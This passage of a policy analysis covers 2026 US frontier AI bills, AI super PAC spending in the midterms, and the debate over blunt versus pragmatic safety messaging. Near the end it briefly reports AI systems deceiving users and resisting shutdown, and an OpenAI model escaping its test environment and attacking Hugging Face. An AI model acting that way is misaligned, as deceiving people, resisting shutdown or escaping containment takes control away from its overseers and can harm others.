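They also differed on how urgent a federal law was. Bullock worried that people who rejected the draft outright underestimated the danger of having no federal law, and he wanted critics to help fix the draft or propose a serious alternative. In the June statement, Carson treated the loss of state power as the greater danger and suggested no amendments.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI took a position between theirs. He praised the draft for being bipartisan and for addressing loss of control, but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock's one-to-one trade would probably meet that condition. Some Republicans would have refused even that trade. Chip Roy, a conservative congressman from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing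 the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### The July version of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier AI part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported both versions, as saying that "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" had produced a better bill. Peters named no organization, but he credited outside influence more directly than anyone has for the White House's measures.

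The override changed the most. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could no longer impose new duties on developers covering outside audits, incident reports, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the clause targets. The bill expressly preserved laws protecting minors, so Idaho's chatbot law would have been much less likely to be overridden. This was close to the trade Bullock had called reasonable.

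The FRONTIER Act also counted a developer's spending, whereas the state laws exempt developers with low revenue from the heavier duties however much they spend. The bill's middle tier would require a safety framework and a yearly audit from developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs. Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such costs would also need a licensed auditor to assess their safeguards continuously.

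The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the first text in this series that would let the government stop a model. An auditor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, without warning if there is no time to give one. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison.

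The bill also made this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials had used export law against Anthropic six weeks earlier, and the clause would have made that harder to repeat. But an official could still have restricted a model by claiming another reason, such as keeping it away from foreign users.

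Carson was warmer in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* than he had been in June. He was pleased that the sponsors had dealt with some of the critics' concerns, but he still objected to the timing, because the override would take effect at once while the market for private auditors would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support his objection, since developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and hire their first auditors. If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, the day New York's law takes effect, companies might not have had to publish a framework under any law until 2028.

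Carson also pointed out that the new override had no end date, that whistleblowers had no channel for reporting violations, and that the loosely drafted bill might still override laws protecting patients and consumers. His most basic complaint was about who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Under the bill, safeguards were acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and the developer would make that calculation first. A company that expected its model to cure diseases could use the test to justify a considerable risk.

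The July bill was weaker than the June draft on funding, the issue that mattered most to Bullock. It created an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write the rules and license the auditors, but the sponsors' summary lists no section on funding, and the bill dropped the $100 million a year for CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected to this. Unless Congress funded the office separately, the states would have given up their powers to an agency with hardly any staff.

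Caleb Knapp, who works on policy at the Alliance for Secure AI, wanted to keep the dispute over state laws from blocking the rest of a federal AI bill. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, argued that a bill should be judged by whether it improves oversight, not by whether it settles every question about state authority. He thought fears of a patchwork of state laws were largely unfounded, because California, New York and Illinois were in effect setting a national standard. On that view, Congress could leave preemption out of the bill. Knapp did not say what would persuade Obernolte, who had worked for preemption for over a year, to support a bill without it.

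### The Senate talks and the September letter

The Senate was working on its own bill. In September, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters report, adds that the government could block the release of certain unsafe models and that companies could contest this in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, and they still disagreed about who should run the safety tests, with Klobuchar insisting on a role for government experts.

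Cruz described the subject of the talks as biological and nuclear threats. Five days after the Reuters report, 20 organizations sent Senate leaders a letter that also emphasized loss of control. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), said that recent incidents showed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". It set three minimum terms for a federal law:

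- The government, not the companies, must set binding safety standards.
- Independent evaluations of advanced models must be mandatory.
- Federal rules must be a floor, so that states can add stronger ones.

The signatories included the Alliance for Secure AI, the Future of Life Institute, Encode, Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed. Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's law, signed as individuals.

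These terms were stricter than Bullock's. A law with strong federal standards and a narrow override of frontier safety laws could meet his terms but not the letter's. The July FRONTIER Act would have failed the third term and arguably the first, since it let developers initially decide what risk was acceptable. The Senate plan, as Reuters described it, would also have failed the third. LawAI did not sign the letter, but that alone is weak evidence of disagreement, since a legal institute may have other reasons not to sign a lobbying letter.

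On 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had come to a standstill. Cruz said that the two parties had not agreed on a bill and that his committee could not take one up until after the election. He had already canceled a committee session on the bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. His public statements do not show whether the override, the safety tests or the approaching election did most to stop the talks.

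Anthropic then drafted its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Other safety advocates also criticized the draft. Many had worked with Anthropic on chip controls and state laws, but by this point they were asking for considerably more than the company was.

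### Three bills without an override

On 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a fuller discussion draft followed in early December. Representative Sara Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan had meanwhile revised the FRONTIER Act.

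*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require outside evaluation of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
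| Chamber | House | House | Senate |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Models must meet safety standards set by the government | The government must approve each model |
| Power to stop a model | Yes | Yes, with emergency orders available almost at once | Yes, including by refusing approval |
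| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require people to oversee the work, so CAISI could in effect ban AI research done entirely by AI. The draft openly addresses a danger that the Center for AI Policy had addressed only indirectly in 2025, in the language of security audits.

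The MONITOR Act would give the government the most routine control, and therefore the most room for political favoritism, because developers would need permission to release any advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act appears to meet all three terms in the September letter. The revised FRONTIER Act meets the second and third but not the first, because it has no binding standards. The sponsors may have been responding to the letter, to the summer's incidents or to voters. Beyer cited recent incidents and expert warnings, and said the sponsors were still seeking advice from "experts and safety leaders".

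Dropping preemption of state laws made these bills easier for safety organizations to support, but perhaps harder to pass. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah, who praised it for leaving room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". She evidently did not need preemption to join, but the bill will need many more Republicans unless Democrats can pass it and override a veto without them.

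Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed it in July 2027, the main duties would begin in January 2029. But the bill leaves state laws in place, so California, New York and Illinois could enforce theirs in the meantime. The July FRONTIER Act would have removed this interim protection.

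### Whether Congress must act in place of the states

The argument over who should regulate frontier AI continued even with the override gone from all three bills. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, published on 2 December, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argued that Congress, not the states, must act decisively to control a technology central to national security and foreign relations.

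Their reasoning fits the security framing that many safety organizations adopted in 2025. If AI mainly concerns hostile states, weapons and rivalry with China, it is a matter for the federal government, which runs the armed forces, signs treaties and can classify test results. California can do none of these things. By describing AI as a national security problem, these organizations strengthened the case for federal control, while many of them were also defending the states' right to regulate AI.

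But the need for a federal law does not mean Congress must override state laws. That would be necessary only if state rules interfered with federal ones, for example by forcing a company to publish something that federal officials want kept secret. The three state frontier laws reduce that risk by letting companies redact sensitive material. A better federal law would be a stronger reason to exclude the states, but Congress has not yet passed any law to replace theirs. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to start again. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

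## Election spending by safety advocates

In November 2026, voters elected the Congress that will take up these bills next. Safety advocates and their donors spent tens of millions of dollars on the races, largely because an industry group had threatened the legislators who wrote safety laws.

### Leading the Future's threat

In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other technology investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. It wants light national rules for AI that would override state laws. The group first threatened to run negative ads against candidates whose AI policies would "stifle innovation" or help China, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. In November it said it would target Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress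 in Manhattan.

The threat was credible because the cryptocurrency industry had recently done the same thing. Its super PAC, Fairshake, put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins (digital coins tied to ordinary currencies), according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) recounts that when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake announced that he was leaving "thanks to our efforts". One conspicuous defeat like this may be enough to make other politicians avoid the subject.

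Jacob Eliosoff runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community. He told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that he began giving money because he wanted to step in if politicians felt they "can't say anything" for fear of a rich and ruthless opponent. Other donors also told Curi they worried more about industry money silencing candidates than about party or particular policies.

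### Public First Action and Anthropic's contributions

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, was founded a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. Brad Carson leads it and is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. He was therefore lobbying Congress on AI bills through Americans for Responsible Innovation while Public First Action paid for election campaigns. A lawmaker who heard his objections to the FRONTIER Act probably knew he held both jobs.

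The two networks are built in much the same way, as Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter, shows in its tracker of their committees.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by Carson |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC, led by former Utah congressman Chris Stewart |
| Nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
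| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spent on races by about July 2026 | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |

Public First Action gave its super PACs $24.3 million, most of it to the Democratic committee, according to election filings examined in Bellingcat's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). But the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The filings do not show who gave most of that money or what happened to the portion that didn't go to the super PACs.

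Leading the Future's total is also uncertain. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and Koltai gives the same figure. Citation Needed counted $75.8 million by July. The lower number fits the group's later accounts better, since it had paid out about $52 million shortly before the election and had just over $20 million left afterward. The higher number may include pledges that donors never paid. Brockman, for example, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, according to Curi.

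Anthropic is Public First Action's largest known donor. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift, saying that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to AI safeguards. Anthropic mentioned no limit on how Public First Action could use the money, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the gift as support for candidates. In July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said that neither gift could be used to influence an election.

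This restriction has less effect than it appears to, because when Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's public education work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. The gifts also help the nonprofit stay within the limit on election work by 501(c)(4)s.

Some money from people at Anthropic can go directly to elections. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to a Public First super PAC, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. The company also set up AnthroPAC, a committee that gives to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily and may each contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

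### New York's 12th district

Bores was running in the Democratic primary for an open seat in Manhattan. By 19 February, the industry side had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic committee had responded with $450,000 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race*, 2026). By the vote on 23 June, safety-minded super PACs had spent about $19 million for Bores, and Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against him (Rogelberg, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026).

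Estimates of Public First's share run from $12 million to $15 million, and other super PACs that favor strict AI rules spent the rest. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, which implies about $13 million from Public First.

By then, Leading the Future had endorsed the RAISE Act. CNBC reported that the group still opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for a tougher version than the one the governor signed.

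Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblymember, who won with 39 percent of the vote in a field of five. Neither AI network had backed Lasher, the favorite, who had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, wanted a moratorium on data centers. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

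Leading the Future had defeated Bores, its target, but the nominee was, if anything, worse for the industry. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, thought one could argue that the group should have supported Bores. The group's election-night statement did not mention him.

Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had helped Bores. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and then finished within a few thousand votes of winning. He may be right, but Bores also had $19 million of favorable advertising, which would have helped most candidates.

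Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because the safety side had shown how much money it could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, answered that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed." The safety side did fail to win the seat, but Leading the Future's later behavior supports Carson. A person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the group spent only about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

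Spending by safety advocates contributed to this retreat, but Sledge attributes it mainly to public anger about data centers and jobs, which made the industry's support a liability for candidates. Still, a legislator who sponsored a safety bill in late 2026 had less to fear from Leading the Future than one who had done so a year earlier.

### The November results

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by 6 November. Groups that want stricter rules, which had feared being outspent, spent $44.4 million of this, about 60 percent more than the industry side's $27.9 million. Stan gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Neither total is final, because the committees' post-election reports were not due until 3 December.

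| Backed by | Notable winners | Notable losers |
|---|---|---|
| Public First's Democratic committee | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | |
| Public First's Republican committee | Senator Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat, Florida); candidates in safe seats | Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina), all Republicans |

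Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, will now be in Congress. Rutinel, who campaigned for AI regulation, unseated a Republican whom the Public First network had spent $600,000 opposing (White 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", was Leading the Future's most expensive loss of the general election. Estimates of its spending on her range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

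Public First's attempt to build support in both parties went badly. It had courted Republicans who distrusted large technology companies, but most of those it backed in close races lost. It may have wanted allies in both parties when Congress wrote a federal law, but it came out of the election with more Democratic allies and few new Republican ones.

Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, had the best record. Both mostly attacked candidates instead of supporting them, and all five of Guardrails Alliance's targets and all six of Tomorrow Together's lost. Gage calls the groups "AI populists" because they object mainly to who controls AI and want to make the industry's money a liability for candidates. Guardrails Alliance was founded in June (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*) and has the support of technology workers and teachers' unions.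 Tomorrow Together is led by veterans of Democratic politics.

This score of 11 out of 11 covers ten people, since both groups attacked Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and the other was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. Some Democrats had warned that attacking Democrats could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI.

### What the money achieved

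Democrats won control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). In a year like that, a group that backs Democrats or attacks Republicans will look effective whatever it spends. In Florida's 25th district, the industry group Leading the Future supported Moskowitz, the Democrat, who beat Singer, the Republican supported by Public First. Industry-backed Republicans lost close races elsewhere, so party predicted the results better than AI policy did.

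Candidates whose results went against the national trend are more informative, but there are only a few. Gomez lost in a good year for Democrats, which may mean the attacks on him worked. Ricketts won in a bad year for Republicans, but Public First had spent only $263,000 on him, all of it in his primary, and crypto groups spent $13.5 million against his opponent in the general election.

Win rates are even less useful, because both networks backed candidates who were almost certain to win. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, and Bores was the only Public First candidate to have lost. White explains that crypto committees back likely winners to reward loyal politicians and look powerful. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored in 2026, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Brown, whom Fairshake had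 boasted of removing, returned to the Senate although the industry spent $64 million to stop him. Just before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The advertisements also often did not mention AI, according to Koltai's analysis of more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's committees praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees likewise supported or criticized Trump depending on the audience. This was probably sensible advertising, but a candidate who wins that way has no mandate from voters to regulate AI or leave it alone, and donors can expect at most the candidate's gratitude.

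Many Democrats also raised the subject themselves. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, and cites estimates of about $60 million in spending. The group wants Democrats to keep using that message, so it has reason to stress how common the message was. Even if these figures are too high, the campaigns may have influenced opinion on AI as much as the super PACs did.

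Voters' interest in AI grew. In June, Rogelberg cited research that ranked it 29th of 39 issues in importance. In November, 56 percent of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers were a major or crucial factor in their vote. But because the question combined AI with data centers, the 56 percent may include voters who were angry about a data center's water use but had no opinion on safety tests for frontier models.

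Kovacevich thought the spending was partly a message to politicians. If so, the best evidence of its effect would be whether members of Congress sponsor stronger bills in 2027 and whether they say the election changed their minds. Both networks plan to continue. Carson said Public First "showed our might", and Leading the Future said "2028 will show who actually cares."

### The objection to Anthropic's money

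In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign finance laws, objects to political money from AI companies whether they favor more regulation or less. It counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors, including Anthropic. The center argues that ordinary people's concerns go unheard when a handful of donors dominate the debate over how to regulate their own industry. On this view, the problem remains even though one of the companies asks for more regulation.

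A narrower criticism is that Anthropic supports rules that would benefit its business. It already publishes a safety framework, so a law requiring one would require little change, and export controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. In its February announcement, Anthropic replied that the policies mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. This is a good answer to the charge that it wants to shut out small companies, but a weaker one on large rivals, since a company can accept more scrutiny if it expects its rivals to find that scrutiny harder to handle.

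Public First can also reply that most of its money comes from elsewhere. Anthropic's $20 million was at most a quarter of what the group said it had raised by the end of June, and the July gift would have raised Anthropic's share to about two-fifths. Carson said employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also given. But the nonprofit does not name its donors, so outsiders cannot verify this.

It is harder to judge whether the money changes what safety advocates ask for. Carson told CNBC in July that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law, which is close to Anthropic's position. In September, though, Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter demanding that states stay free to pass stronger rules. Several safety advocates also criticized Anthropic's draft bill in October, so the company's money has not stopped advocates from disagreeing with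 it publicly. It would be more reassuring if Public First spent against a candidate Anthropic favors.

Being associated with an AI company has already hurt safety advocates politically. Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores, yet on the night he won, he described the safety side as one of two AI companies trying to buy a seat.

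## Pragmatism or dilution: the arguments

Critics accused safety organizations of giving up too much to stay relevant, whether they adopted the language of security, backed a chip bill or joined a populist campaign. Defenders usually answered that the organizations had adapted to a hostile government and kept their aims. The dispute is hard to settle because people use "dilution" to mean anything from changing a word on a cover page to abandoning the cause.

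### What counts as dilution

An organization dilutes its aims if it drops a goal, stops mentioning a risk, or accepts a premise that defeats the goal. Changing its wording or reordering its priorities does not by itself count as dilution.

| Change | How to recognize it | Example | Dilution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | The demand is the same under another name | The Center for AI Policy asked for "national security audits" while its model bill stayed much the same | No |
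| New order of priority | The old concern is still there, but lower on the list | The Alliance for Secure AI campaigned on job losses, then praised a bill for addressing loss of control | No |
| Dropped goal | The organization stops asking for it, even when a chance comes | Secure AI Project would fit if it had given up on audits after California cut them, but it argued for them again in Illinois | Yes |
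| Dropped risk | Officials who read its advice would not learn that it worries about this risk | The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's March 2025 summary did not mention loss of control | Yes, for those readers |
| Self-defeating premise | If the premise is true, it is a good reason to reject the organization's main demand | An organization tells senators that America must win the AI race, then asks them for a pause | Yes |

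A goal here means an outcome, such as a government being able to stop a dangerous model. Particular policies go out of date. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for any model trained with about 10²⁵ operations, would have basically unworkable demands today. An organization that replaced such demands with better ones would not be diluting its goal.

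An organization can also return to a risk it has stopped mentioning. The Action Fund had been silent on loss of control, but it signed the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders that stressed the subject. After that summer's incidents, raising it carried much less political risk than it would have in March 2025.

The premises that organizations adopt need the closest reading. MIRI told the White House that it favored continued American technological leadership, although it wanted frontier development to stop worldwide. Those views are compatible, since the leading country is best placed to propose a halt. The premise that "America must win" is different because it makes a halt look like defeat.

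### The pragmatic case

Leicht makes the fullest version of the pragmatic case in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, published days after Vance's speech in Paris. He argues that in 2023 politicians knew they did not understand AI and welcomed anyone who could explain it, so safety experts could recommend their own policies while explaining it. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met prominent safety advocates repeatedly, and Leicht credits those meetings with leading to Britain's AI safety institute and the first summit.

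By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and an aide could find out with one search which side a visitor had taken on SB 1047. Experts who no longer seemed neutral needed the sources of influence other lobbyists have, and Leicht thought they had none. Voters approved of safety rules in polls but did not rank them among their priorities, and neither party had made them part of its program. Proposals can sometimes pass quietly with votes from both parties, but only if they cost little, because a costly one gives somebody a reason to fight it publicly.

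The partisan label was the worst of these problems. Leicht wrote that safety policy was associated with Democrats closely enough for Republicans to punish it, but too loosely for it to benefit when Democrats won. Competition within a party could make the label harder to remove. According to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*, Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, noticed a candidate running to the left of Scott Wiener on AI safety and thought this might be the first attempt to make real questions of frontier AI governance political. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* proposes that, as a precaution, prominent safety advocates stop commenting publicly on housing, campus culture and other unrelated subjects, which they could do without giving up any safety demands.

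Pragmatists also value small gains because expertise takes years to build and official interest in AI safety has "waxed and waned dramatically", according to Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*. If CAISI had closed in 2025, the White House would have had much less to work with when Mythos appeared. Bullock made a similar argument for passing a federal law before an emergency.

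This is a good defense of keeping access to policymakers, but Leicht did not think a new vocabulary would be enough. He thought officials would notice that the new head of AI security looked a lot like the old head of AI safety, and would ask what had changed. He argued that organizations had to give up some of their 2023 recommendations first, and he saw little discussion of which ones. In his list of 2025 essays in *Threading the Needle*, Leicht also warns against transparent opportunism and against treating AI's move into national security as inevitable. A consistent pragmatist would therefore trade away real demands, which is closer to dropping a goal than changing the wording is.

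His advice about what to avoid has a mixed record. He called state bills a "poisoned" win that would burden the movement with other people's bad laws. But California, New York and Illinois then passed the only American laws written specifically to make frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and members of Congress copied from them. He was more nearly right that coalitions with workers and with opponents of data centers would make later changes of direction harder.

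### The case for candor

Nate Soares argued the opposite in mid-2025 in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so an advocate who seems embarrassed about extinction teaches them to find it embarrassing. He recalls a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start within three years.

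Soares also thinks a mild demand can make a grave warning less believable. If people expected everyone to die, he asks, why would they propose a bill about annual reports? He had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction. One of them, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that the message had failed, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance talked about safety rules as if AI were an ordinary industry. He concedes that he and his friend each interpreted the same events to fit what they already believed.

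SB 1047 is a poor example for Soares. It would have required developers to hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk, a far stronger requirement than annual reports. SB 53 required less, and Newsom signed it a few months after the essay, much as the friend would have predicted. Soares could answer that a law with small fines does not address the danger that worries him. That is a fair objection to the law's contents, but it does not show that blunter language would have produced a stronger law.

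His own evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most of the elected officials they asked declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised it privately would do so in public. This suggests that officials can hear the argument without dismissing it, but it is weaker evidence about what they will vote for.

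ControlAI bases its case more on trust. García Martínez argues in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that advocates who change their message to suit a party lose credibility once people compare what they were told. British lawmakers were very surprised to hear that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to. In February 2025, an American advocate quoted in the same essay met a member of Congress who did not know that people cannot simply read how a language model reaches its answers. Officials who have heard only about hackers and hostile states are likely to prepare only for those. Trump's June 2026 order has that gap, since it would not cover a deceptive model unless the model was also good at hacking.

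Advocates can be this candid and still compromise. García Martínez advises campaigners to decide which parts of a policy are essential and give way on the rest, as someone who wants a price on carbon might accept either a tax or a trading scheme. This fits the definition of dilution above fairly well. An advocate may bargain over how to reach a goal but should not hide the reason for wanting it.

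### Evidence on blunt messages

ControlAI's British campaign is the best practical test, because staffers and MPs who saw its statement early on told its staff to drop the word "extinction", saying nobody would sign anything containing it. The statement still opens by saying that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads want reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. García Martínez held 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them with lawmakers in person, and more than 100 lawmakers had signed by the end of that period.

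The insiders were wrong, but the result has limits. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting may already be curious. The wording is also easier to accept than it sounds, since a signatory agrees that famous people have warned of extinction, while the statement's own claim about superintelligence concerns national and global security. ControlAI, in other words, used the security framing too. And although García Martínez describes the message as spreading faster and faster, signatures do not show this. The campaign passed 100 around its first anniversary and had 125 five months later, by the count lgonza gives, which is a slower rate than in the first year. In late July the figure was still "more than 125", according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

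There is no comparable American list of signatories. *The current bottleneck is political will* counts 40 current members of Congress, about 7 percent, who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, up from a handful in early 2023. Discussing a danger does not imply supporting a law, however. The number also rose while blunt campaigners, cautious think tanks and the AI companies were all talking to Congress, so nobody can say whose approach raised it.

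Messages about extinction do badly with the general public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found existential risk the weakest theme. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, published a randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then answered questions about their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some behavior as well as opinion. However, the group had cautioned in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that a message can work in an experiment and fail to mobilize anyone outside it.

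Protest turnout is consistent with the trial. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026.

Polls about policies look better for the blunt side than tests of messages do. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a June poll in which 1,007 likely US voters chose between pairs of approaches. Sixty-six percent chose mandatory standards over a ban on more powerful AI, but 63 percent chose such a ban over no regulation. A campaign for a ban would therefore start with more support than the industry's position, but much less than a campaign for standards. Forced choices do not measure how much voters care, which was Leicht's complaint about favorable polls in 2025.

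Citing a real incident may matter more than choosing between blunt and moderate wording. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests, in which focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women rated a message as they heard it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script supported its warning of catastrophe with quotes from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the quotes with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The firm says this version had a sizable persuasive effect. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

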